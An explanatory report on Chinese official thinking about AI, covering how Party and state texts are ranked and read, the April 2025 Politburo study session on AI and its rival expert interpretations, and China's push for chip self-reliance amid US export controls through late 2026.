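# Chinese Official Thinking on AI Development: Self-Reliance, Orderly Development and the AI+ Initiative

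## How China's leadership sets AI policy, and what it had said before 2025

Official Chinese thinking on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the aims, instructions and warnings that the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, and of the government it directs, have published since 2017. It has three main themes. Self-reliance (自立自强) is the Party's aim that China should be able to build key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. Orderly development (有序发展) is growth that officials coordinate and keep within safety and political limits. The AI+ Initiative (人工智能+) is the national policy of using AI in every industry, in public services and in government.

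Western researchers disagree about how to interpret these themes. Some see a country racing the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Others see a state mainly interested in diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use across an economy. A race to AGI depends on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and on a lot of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Diffusion can work with models somewhat behind the frontier if they are cheap and people find uses for them. Much of the evidence fits either interpretation, since the same data centre can train a frontier model or run a hospital's software. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is also ambiguous, and translators render it sometimes as AGI and sometimes as the weaker "general-purpose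 AI".

### Who speaks for the system

The Party holds political power and controls state bodies through reporting lines and through Party committees inside them, as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 guide to the bureaucracy. Xi Jinping, the general secretary, is the top leader and heads the Politburo, a body of 24 senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee. Both act in the name of the Central Committee, a few hundred members whom a Party Congress elects every five years. Party commissions for fields such as finance, science and cyberspace pass political direction down to the ministries. Xi has centralized decision-making. *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022), from the USCC, a US congressional commission on China, described a growing number of top-down mandates and tighter central enforcement.

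The State Council, China's cabinet, is led by Premier Li Qiang. It issued the two major national AI plans, in 2017 and 2025, while the ministries and agencies below it wrote almost all of the regulations. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, leads AI+ and coordinates AI policy across departments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates algorithms, chatbots and online content. It is also the office of a Party commission, which gives it a short reporting line to the leadership. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran AI policy in 2017 but now mostly advises on scientific strategy and funds national projects.

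Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, treat the order in which government bodies sign a joint regulation as a partial measure of their influence. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, which Singer and Sheehan take as a sign of its growing influence.

What a province does can differ substantially from what Beijing orders. Five provinces have more people than Germany, Parton notes in *China watching in the 'New Era'* (2022), a guide that draws on four decades of following Chinese politics. National leaders tend to rise through provincial and city posts, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, so a provincial Party secretary has a personal reason to act visibly on the latest priority.

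### Which texts carry most authority

The table runs from the highest authority to the lowest. The order is approximate because formal rank and political weight do not always match.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it is for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report or Central Committee decision | Central Committee | Sets the Party's line for years ahead | July 2024 decision calling for an AI safety supervision system |
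| Five-year plan | Central Committee proposes, State Council drafts, legislature approves | Sets economic and social goals | 15th plan, 2026–2030 |
| "Opinion" or plan on one subject | Central Committee or State Council | Instructs ministries and provinces | 2017 AI plan; August 2025 AI+ policy |
| Leader's speech or Politburo readout | Xi, usually through state media | Fixes the leader's view and the vocabulary | 2018 and 2025 sessions on AI |
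| Government work report | Premier | Lists the year's tasks | First mention of AI+, March 2024 |
| Ministry plan or opinion | One or more ministries | Supplies measures and deadlines | "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, December 2025 |
| Article in *Qiushi*, the Party journal | A leader, official or scholar | Explains doctrine | MIIT minister's article, May 2026 |

Formally, a text that a committee has approved outranks anything one leader says. Xi delivers the Party Congress report on behalf of the outgoing Central Committee, so it ranks first. Snape's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* calls it arguably the most important of all Party documents.

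Xi's speeches are the hardest item to place in the table. They assign no budget and name no responsible ministry, but officials borrow from them when writing the documents that do. For example, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, notes that MIIT's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 Politburo session. Given how far Xi has centralised authority, his speeches may well matter more than their row in the table suggests.

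A State Council "opinion" (意见) is an instruction, despite the English translation. Parton says it usually sets out a guiding ideology, principles and targets, then the means of reaching them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) explains that 国发 in a document's serial code marks it as issued by the full State Council, while 国办发 marks it as issued by the council's general office. Ministries also issue opinions, but these carry less force. For example, eight bodies led by MIIT signed the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which the ministry posted in January 2026.

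An article in *Qiushi* carries about as much authority as its author. On 16 May 2026, according to the consultancy Trivium China (2026), the MIIT minister Li Lecheng used the journal to lay out an economic strategy centred on manufacturing. Officials under Li have good reason to treat his article as guidance, whereas a scholar's essay in the same journal would not bind anyone.

### How officials and outsiders read them

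Under Xi, the Politburo has held a "collective study session" roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An expert lectures, members discuss the subject, and Xi gives a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a readout, which summarises the speech but not the lecture.

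The sessions are carefully planned. One professor needed more than three months to prepare a 2013 lecture, ChinaTalk reports, and the organisers may hold up to three dress rehearsals. Sessions therefore tend to publicise a view the leader already holds. Action still sometimes follows. A session on the governance of military affairs in July 2023 came before a purge that removed nine generals that December.

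Drafters reuse stock phrases, so experienced readers look for what has changed. Parton advises comparing each speech with earlier ones, noting which words and people are missing, and reading the passage on remaining problems, which usually reveals more than the passage on achievements. The comparison has to go back far enough to show whether a phrase is new. "Application-oriented" (应用导向) was in the headline of the April 2025 readout on AI, and ChinaTalk listed it among the new elements after comparing that readout with the one from 2018. The phrase had become more prominent, but the State Council had already told officials to "remain oriented toward application" in its 2017 plan.

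Central policy documents often set a broad goal, and lower levels of government work out the means. In 2015 the State Council issued guiding opinions on "Internet+", a campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries. Officials then wrote a three-year AI plan to carry them out, which CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018) records that MIIT did the same for the 2017 plan, adding concrete metrics for the period to 2020. Liaoning, a northeastern province with a heavy industrial base, responded to AI+ with a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Singer and Sheehan, writing before the State Council had issued its detailed AI+ policy, described the initiative as "more like a policy meme", a rallying cry that let everyone down the line mobilise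 resources. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the city of Chongqing now has its own five-year plan for AI, with robotics and industry-specific agents among its priorities.

Some statistical evidence supports the view that the centre sets direction and the provinces fill in the details. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) used an automatic classifier on pairs of related Chinese AI-policy documents from 1980 to 2024. Changes of direction were more common in national and ministerial texts than in provincial ones, especially under Xi, even though provincial documents made up the vast majority of the pairs. The finding is only suggestive, because a model assigned the labels.

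The quickest response to a central text is often a declaration of agreement, or *biaotai* (表态). Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that after the April 2025 session, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong convened special meetings to implement Xi's instructions, and Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, pledged to "accelerate AI+ initiatives". Such a pledge shows that the province received the leadership's message, but not that it has the money or a sensible use for the technology.

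### What a public text reveals about private beliefs

These documents are good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to do, because the Party has to instruct its members and publishes much of that instruction. Parton cites a 2011 Central Committee decision on culture, which set out the tighter control of media, education and the internet that later surprised foreigners. Parton also gives examples that call for caution. In 2013 the Central Committee promised the market a larger role in allocating resources, but Parton discounts this promise because a Leninist party will not give up control of the economy. Officials also announced a property tax several times over a decade without visible progress.

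The same texts are much weaker evidence of what Xi or his colleagues expect AI to become. Anonymous drafters write most of the big documents and set-piece speeches. Zhao's *Ghostwriters of Reform* looks back on four decades of that work, in which good drafting meant learning to "dance in shackles". What the texts omit is also hard to interpret. In DigiChina's forum *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI*, Helen Toner of CSET observed that the April 2025 readout did not mention large language models (the systems behind chatbots), AGI or superintelligence. She inferred that the leaders did not want to make those subjects central for an outside audience, and "perhaps" not in their own thinking either. Other contributors drew bolder conclusions, and they disagreed. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society concluded from the same readout that it was "game on for AI supremacy", while Kristy Loke, an independent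 researcher, concluded that the government thinks it can win through adoption instead of a race to AGI.

Some decisions are never published. Sheehan writes that the leadership apparently made the NDRC the coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT appeared, and that it never announced this. Published documents would have offered little evidence of the change beyond the order of signatures.

### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek

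The State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan set out its goals in three steps, according to DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017).

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
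| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan said the country lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It called for companies to choose the technical routes and for the government to plan, support, regulate and guard security. It also called for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable", a phrase leaders later repeated almost word for word. The plan hardly mentioned general intelligence.

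Investment and provincial support for AI grew after the plan, though the plan was not the only cause because a boom was already under way. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11 per cent in 2016. Provinces and cities built research parks and offered subsidies as they competed to become national AI hubs.

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its first study session on AI. The lecturer was Gao Wen, a computer scientist who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan. According to DigiChina's translation of the readout, *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), Xi described AI as a technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along behind it, and as a means for China to gain the initiative in global technological competition. He wanted core technologies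 "firmly grasped in our own hands". He also said that development should follow demand and the market, and that officials should study the risks. Self-reliance, practical use and international rivalry were thus themes of official thinking well before the chatbot era.

Over the next few years, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party grew confident that the country had largely caught up with the United States. In 2020 the government began disciplining its technology companies, and the CAC went on to write rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, undermined the belief that China had caught up. It came out just after Washington had restricted exports of advanced chips, and during a severe economic slowdown in China.

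In 2023 China's leaders both promoted AI and warned of its risks. On 28 April the Politburo called for attention to the development of general artificial intelligence (通用人工智能), for an "innovation ecosystem" around it and for risk prevention. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, identifies this as the first Politburo readout to promote general AI. Within weeks Beijing's city government published measures to pool compute and training data for developers of large models, and proposed work on aligning models with human intentions. In early May Xi urged the country to seize the opportunities of AI, the second such statement in under a fortnight, as Che reported in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence*. On 30 May a Party meeting chaired by Xi warned of AI's risks and called for stronger national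 security measures, according to the Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023).

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) draft rules for generative AI, released in April 2023, would have required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all training data and output, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars objected in public, and companies including Baidu lobbied quietly. The July version adopted many of their suggestions. "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," an analysis by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, reflected the new mood.

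AI+ entered the official vocabulary on 5 March 2024, when Li delivered the *Report on the Work of the Government* (2024) to the National People's Congress, the legislature. In a brief passage, the report said the government would step up research and application in big data and AI, launch an "AI Plus initiative" and build competitive digital industry clusters, in the wording of Global Times' *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024). Trivium China's *Beijing teases new AI Plus initiative in Government Work Report* (2024) shows that the term was new to professional analysts of Chinese technology policy. The State Council issued a full policy under that name almost a year and a half later.

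DeepSeek, a little-known company with ties to a Chinese hedge fund, released models in December 2024 and January 2025 that anyone could download. These models, above all the reasoning model R1, performed comparably to the best American systems of the time. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders seemed surprised by this success and gained confidence from it. The leaders invited AI entrepreneurs to high-level Party meetings, and local governments and state-owned firms hurried to install DeepSeek's models. But private venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025, compared with a year earlier. The state also became more involved with DeepSeek. Provincial authorities reportedly began to screen its potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports.

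Singer and Sheehan describe these episodes as part of a cycle in which leaders loosen control when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. The crackdown after 2020 and the softer rules of 2023 fit reasonably well, but two shifts are weak evidence of a pattern. Singer and Sheehan treat 2025 as a departure, because confidence in Chinese AI had recovered but the economy had not. Loke doubts that DeepSeek changed the strategy at all. The government work report of March 2025 reaffirmed AI+ (China Policy, *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative*), and on 25 April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. ChinaTalk points out that these sessions usually take a few months to draft and rehearse, so if preparations began in January, when R1 appeared, they would have finished at about that date.

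## The April 2025 Politburo session on AI

Xinhua published its readout of the session on 26 April 2025. The headline states the three themes of official thinking: persist in self-reliance, stress practical application, and promote the healthy and orderly development of AI. Most of the readout's eight paragraphs summarize Xi's speech. AI was then the only subject in science and technology to have had two Politburo study sessions, according to Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025).

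The English versions of the text differ at several points that matter to the debate over it. On 28 April, CSET completed the translation that many American analysts used. The official English text is Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). CSIS, a Washington think tank, prints a third translation alongside the Chinese text in *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

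### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

In the opening paragraph Xi tells officials to make full use of the "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), in which the state mobilises money, institutes and firms behind chosen technologies while relying heavily on companies and markets. He then turns to self-reliance and application, and says AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction. He does not define "orderly" anywhere in the readout. The formal subject of the session was strengthening both the development and the supervision of AI.

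Xi calls AI a strategic technology that is changing how people produce and live, and credits the Party with a "comprehensive and systematic leap" in China's AI strength. He then concedes that China still has shortcomings and weaknesses in basic theory and key core technologies, which are much the same gaps that the State Council listed in its 2017 plan. CSET's translation omits this sentence, so its readers can't tell which disparities Xi means when he next tells officials to "face disparities head-on". The sentence appears in the CSIS text and in the Chinese copy that the Zhejiang Department of Transport posted, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*.

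The fourth paragraph covers how China might get ahead in the most detail. Xi says that to take the lead and win an advantage in AI, the country must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He wants officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software (the operating systems, programming frameworks and similar software that AI applications run on), and to build a system of hardware and software that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控), meaning that foreign governments or firms cannot cut it off or interfere with it. The paragraph ends with a call to use AI to change how scientists do research.

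Xi then lists China's strengths as abundant data, a complete industrial system, many possible uses for AI and a very large market. All four help a country put AI to work, and data also helps to train models. He does not list compute as a strength, but he wants officials to coordinate the building of computing infrastructure and to open up data for sharing. He also wants companies to lead an innovation system that includes universities, research institutes and users. That system should upgrade traditional industries and develop emerging and "future" ones. CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* records that the Politburo held a separate session on future industries in January 2026.

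Chinese innovation had long relied on universities and state institutes, the "national teams". Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* says the top leadership had never before explicitly endorsed giving companies the lead. This claim is probably too strong for AI, because the 2017 plan had already left the choice of technical routes to companies. But Xi's endorsement carries more weight than a line in a State Council plan, and it came three months after a private company had produced R1.

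The sixth paragraph lists policy tools: intellectual property rules, taxes and public spending, government procurement, access to facilities, and finance for technology companies. CSET translates the idiom about technology finance literally, as an order to write "financing documents". Xi also asks for AI education at every stage of schooling and better ways to evaluate and support researchers. He sets no budget or deadline for any of this, as is usual in his speeches.

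At the start of the paragraph on risk, Xi says AI brings opportunities China has never had before (前所未有) and risks and challenges it has never met before (前所未遇). Most translators use "unprecedented" for both phrases. Xi calls for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical guidelines. He also wants systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

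According to the last paragraph of the session's readout, AI "can be an international public good" that benefits humanity, and China should cooperate widely, help Global South countries build technical capacity, and push for global governance rules and standards soon.

### Comparison with 2018

DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the earlier readout makes a close comparison possible.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
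|---|---|---|
| Subject of the session | Current state and trends of AI development | Strengthening AI development and supervision |
| Kind of development | "Healthy" | "Healthy and orderly" |
| Features or techniques named | Deep learning, human-machine cooperation, group intelligence, autonomous operation | None |
| Core technologies named | None | High-end chips, foundational software |
| Language of rivalry | "Global science and technology competition" | Taking the lead and winning an advantage |
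| Uses named | Industry, health, education, housing, elder care, public security, government | Industry, scientific research |
| Risk | Two sentences inside a paragraph on livelihoods and public services | A paragraph of its own |
| International cooperation | None | A paragraph of its own |

Much of the rest was unchanged from 2018. In both years Xi worried about basic research, saw China's data and market as strengths, and asked for more trained people. The closing phrase on safety is also the same in Chinese, though English readers may miss this. The word 安全 means both "safe" and "secure", and DigiChina chose "secure" in 2018, while most translators chose "safe" in 2025.

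The row on uses is surprising because the 2025 readout gives application a higher priority but gives officials less idea of what to apply AI to. ChinaTalk takes the new prominence of "application-oriented" to imply more interest in spreading existing technologies than in creating new ones. Yet it is the 2018 readout that has a long passage on using AI in hospitals, schools, homes and smart cities, and on predicting what the public will need from government. The 2025 text includes none of that, nor does it mention AI+ by name, although the premier had done so in two successive work reports. Perhaps the drafters saw no need to repeat a programme already under way.

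The language on risk changed more clearly. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision had called only for a system of AI safety supervision, without listing its parts. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes the April session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response as one of the most specific passages on safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

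### The choice of lecturer

Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo, is a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and was its president from 2003 to 2014. In 1986 he and a former supervisor founded an institute of AI and robotics there, China's first dedicated AI research institution, according to Geopolitechs. He later started a national contest for self-driving vehicles. He specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, which involve interpreting images and other signals.

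Several analysts saw the choice of Zheng as a signal. AI Safety in China noted that he had rarely discussed large models in public, and inferred that the leadership's interest extends well beyond general-purpose frontier systems. Toner similarly wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the Politburo did not seem especially interested in the booming areas of AI. ChinaTalk wrote that Zheng's work on robots and industrial automation matches the state's hope that AI will upgrade manufacturing.

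ChinaTalk reports that since at least 2016, Zheng has described three great challenges for AI: getting machines to learn without teachers, to perceive and understand the world as people do, and to acquire self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. The third is much more ambitious than factory automation. Zheng has also called AI a double-edged sword and warned that technology has caused disasters before. ChinaTalk adds that Gao Wen, the 2018 lecturer, co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to the security risks of AGI. It suggests that Xi's chosen experts resemble Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two AI pioneers known for their warnings about the technology.

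Two appointments are weak evidence for that interpretation. Zheng was a delegate to three Party Congresses and a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, so political trust and standing could explain the invitation without reference to large models.

### What the silence on AGI means

The readout did not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. Toner presented this as part of a broader pattern in which the messaging had barely changed while the technology had changed a great deal. The comparison with 2018 supports her on most points, but Xi's 2018 remarks did refer to deep learning, the leading technique at the time, while the 2025 readout referred only to "new-generation" AI.

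The omission is not good evidence of indifference, because leaders addressed AI elsewhere that spring. Li Yanhong, head of the search company Baidu, pointed out in *紧抓AI智能体爆发元年机遇 推动新质生产力加快发展*, an essay for the People's Daily website, that the premier's work report in March included the term "large models" (大模型) for the first time and promised support for their wide use. On 29 April, four days after the session, Xi visited the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, an incubator with more than 100 companies. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) linked the trip to the Politburo meeting. Xi said during the visit that AI was "entering a phase of explosive growth".

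Xi also joined a discussion among young developers at the incubator. Its theme was "the autonomous evolution of next-generation intelligent agents", according to Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai, stresses building globally influential sci-tech innovation hub* (2025). Many AI safety researchers worry about this topic. Later that morning, his official schedule included a showroom of consumer gadgets, where he tried on a pair of smart glasses. Xi had clearly heard of large models and agents, but neither event is strong evidence of his expectations for them.

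An article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, went further. Beijing Normal University (2025) reprinted it in a study pack that May. It belongs to a series in which experts discuss Xi's economic writings, and it opens by quoting his words at the April session. The rest is about large models. It sets out five levels of development:

1. acquiring knowledge and reasoning;
2. combining text with images and other media, with deeper reasoning;
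3. humanlike senses and a connection to the physical world;
4. machines that learn on their own;
5. machine self-awareness.

The article places the world's current models at the boundary between the second and third levels and predicts that they will advance faster towards 通用人工智能. Here it defines the ambiguous term as systems that learn efficiently, generalise, and can set and complete tasks by themselves in complex, changing environments, which is much closer to AGI than to "general-purpose AI". The article recommends building an original Chinese body of technology aimed at this goal and researching "superalignment", meaning methods that would let people keep effective oversight of a superintelligence.

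Experts wrote this, and it does not bind officials. But editors at the Party's newspaper evidently saw no conflict between Xi's April instructions and an argument for pursuing general AI, so it is hard to read the readout as a decision against AGI. The readout did not order officials to build AGI either. Its instructions were about chips, basic research, industry and risk.

### The expert readings against the text

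Triolo saw a contest for supremacy, and his reading is well supported on hardware. He described the order on chips as a direct response to the threat of falling behind, which Chinese leaders probably regard as existential. Washington was then preparing the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule that would have sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced AI computing. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, called the session more bad news for the American chipmaker Nvidia and more good news for Huawei, its Chinese rival. It also read the readout's closing paragraph on the Global South as a clever answer to the draft rule. The readout does not mention the United States or export controls, but the timing makes both inferences reasonable.

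"Supremacy" is harder to find in the text. The nearest phrase is 赢得优势, which CSET translates as "win superiority", the official English version as "secure a competitive edge", and CSIS as "gain an advantage". The milder translations are safer, because the opening paragraph also uses 优势 for the "advantages" of the whole-nation system. The word "competition" (竞争), prominent in 2018, does not appear. Other officials were blunter. Ten days before the session, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in *Qiushi* that AI was intensifying global competition and that advanced nations were maliciously trying to block latecomers, as AI Safety in China reported. Rivalry was surely on the leaders' minds, but a government that fears losing its supply of chips would issue the same order on hardware whether it hoped to dominate AI or only to avoid dependence. Kevin Neville, another contributor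 to DigiChina's forum, took the second view and saw the language of self-reliance as a way of managing exposure to shocks that every major country faces.

The text supports a weaker version of Loke's claim that China expects to win through adoption, in which wide use is one of two priorities and frontier research is the other. The headline, the four strengths and the leading role for companies all favour Loke's claim. Loke connected it to the government's choices after ChatGPT, when officials worked on making compute and data more widely available instead of putting most resources behind a few chosen AGI developers. But in the fourth paragraph, Xi makes an advantage in AI depend on breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and the chip order follows directly. That sentence would be an odd way to introduce a plan to win through adoption alone. ChinaTalk reached a similar position, finding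 no single technological goal in the readout but observing that a push for general intelligence would also require national planning of compute and data.

Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute argued in the forum that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided that it has economic value and basic safety mechanisms. She based part of her case on Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift", a term that AI researchers abroad use for leaps in capability and that *People's Daily* had used in several senses that March. But the full expression in the readout, 科研范式变革, refers more narrowly to using AI to change how scientists do research, so the sentence gives her interpretation little support. Her guess about the wider system is better supported, because the *People's Daily* article also combined progress towards general AI with research on keeping it under human control.

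Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI focused on risk and agreed that the language on it was the strongest yet from the top leadership. Singer concluded that regulatory action was imminent and that China's AI safety community, though still a minority, was gaining influence. Wagner and Zhou were more cautious, arguing that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They traced the monitoring and emergency measures to ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan revised in February 2025, and pointed out that the standards bodies already had detailed work plans. Their reading fits the text better, since Xi asks for faster rule-making but gives no date and mentions no particular law.

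Singer also saw the influence of safety researchers in the phrase "global public good", which an international group of scientists had used in a 2024 statement from Venice. ChinaTalk accepts that the phrase may have reached Xi this way, but identifies two changes. The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when one of them prevents a disaster. Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a paragraph mainly about spreading the technology to poorer countries. He also said "international" (国际), which suggests dealings between states, while the official English translation says "global". ChinaTalk also gives a more cynical reading, in which those countries get a good deal if they work with China.

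The readout does not give examples that would make clear which risks Xi had in mind. Chinese rules at the time dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias, but some standards bodies and security scholars had begun to discuss threats to human survival. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed the dangers of frontier systems at the session.

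## Self-reliance in chips and computing power

When Xi told officials in April 2025 to master high-end chips and foundational software, Chinese companies were training their best models on American processors. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), frontier laboratories such as DeepSeek still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training. They use more Chinese chips for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. China's leaders want to end the country's dependence on American chips, and since 2025 they have been willing to turn those chips away to do it.

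### Where China depends on foreign suppliers

China depends most on foreign suppliers for chip-making equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and export rules have kept them out of China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore has to use older machines. Huawei relies on SMIC, so it cannot get circuits as dense as those TSMC in Taiwan makes for Nvidia.

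An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. US controls have cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest HBM made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, identifies HBM as the main near-term limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make. Huawei has filled part of the gap with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and with slower substitutes. Its current Ascend 950 chips are the first to use memory it designed itself, though the company has disclosed little about how it makes that memory.

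Chinese companies also depend on Nvidia's software. Developers have spent almost two decades writing programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a company that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest much of that code. This helps explain the appeal of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's newest. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese chips have yet to match the H200, which is particularly useful for training when used with Nvidia's software.

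China depends least on foreigners for data centres and models. Its firms can build the halls and power lines themselves, and electricity is plentiful. The country added 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, according to a contributor to DigiChina's March 2026 forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan. The South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) cites an April 2026 Stanford report that found the performance gap between Chinese and American models had largely closed. But Chinese models owe part of their quality to foreign hardware. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. Some of that training may have happened in data centres abroad.

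### How export controls changed Beijing's approach

China's goal of self-reliance in chips predates the US export controls. The State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017. In October 2022, Washington began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, anywhere in China. A year later, US officials broadened the rules to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains.

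Nvidia kept selling to China by designing weaker chips, the H800 and later the H20, that fell below US export limits, and Chinese companies bought them readily. In 2024 Nvidia legally delivered roughly one million chips to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. As long as Nvidia's weaker chips were on sale, Chinese companies had little commercial reason to help replace them with domestic ones.

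In 2025 Beijing began to give Chinese companies a political reason to avoid Nvidia's chips. Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, then relented in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The Financial Times reported that in September the CAC told China's largest internet companies to stop ordering another Nvidia product designed for the Chinese market.

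The H200 was a harder test because it was much more useful to Chinese laboratories. It has over six times the processing performance of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls. After meeting Xi in late 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. From 15 January 2026, US officials reviewed applications case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The conditions included third-party testing in the United States and safeguards against remote use. Washington also collected a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. It approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

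Beijing then kept most of the H200s out of mainland China. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of the chips for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

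The estimate of 600,000 stockpiled chips comes from two unnamed people and warrants some caution. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia shipped most of the stockpile in earlier quarters or the estimate is too high.

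Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing refused the chips in order to secure customers for Chinese chipmakers, even though Nvidia's products are better, according to Technopolis News. The language of planning has also shifted toward self-reliance. Triolo, in DigiChina's forum, points out that officials drafted the previous five-year plan before the main export controls and treated semiconductors as part of ordinary industrial upgrading. The new plan puts much more weight on breaking bottlenecks and securing control of critical technologies. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, noted that it uses military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions".

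In mid-November 2026 Washington also moved to limit Chinese companies' access to chips they rent abroad. American rules already required a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese companies' overseas units, according to official guidance summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others in countries such as Malaysia. A rule of 16 November requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days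 to obtain those licences.

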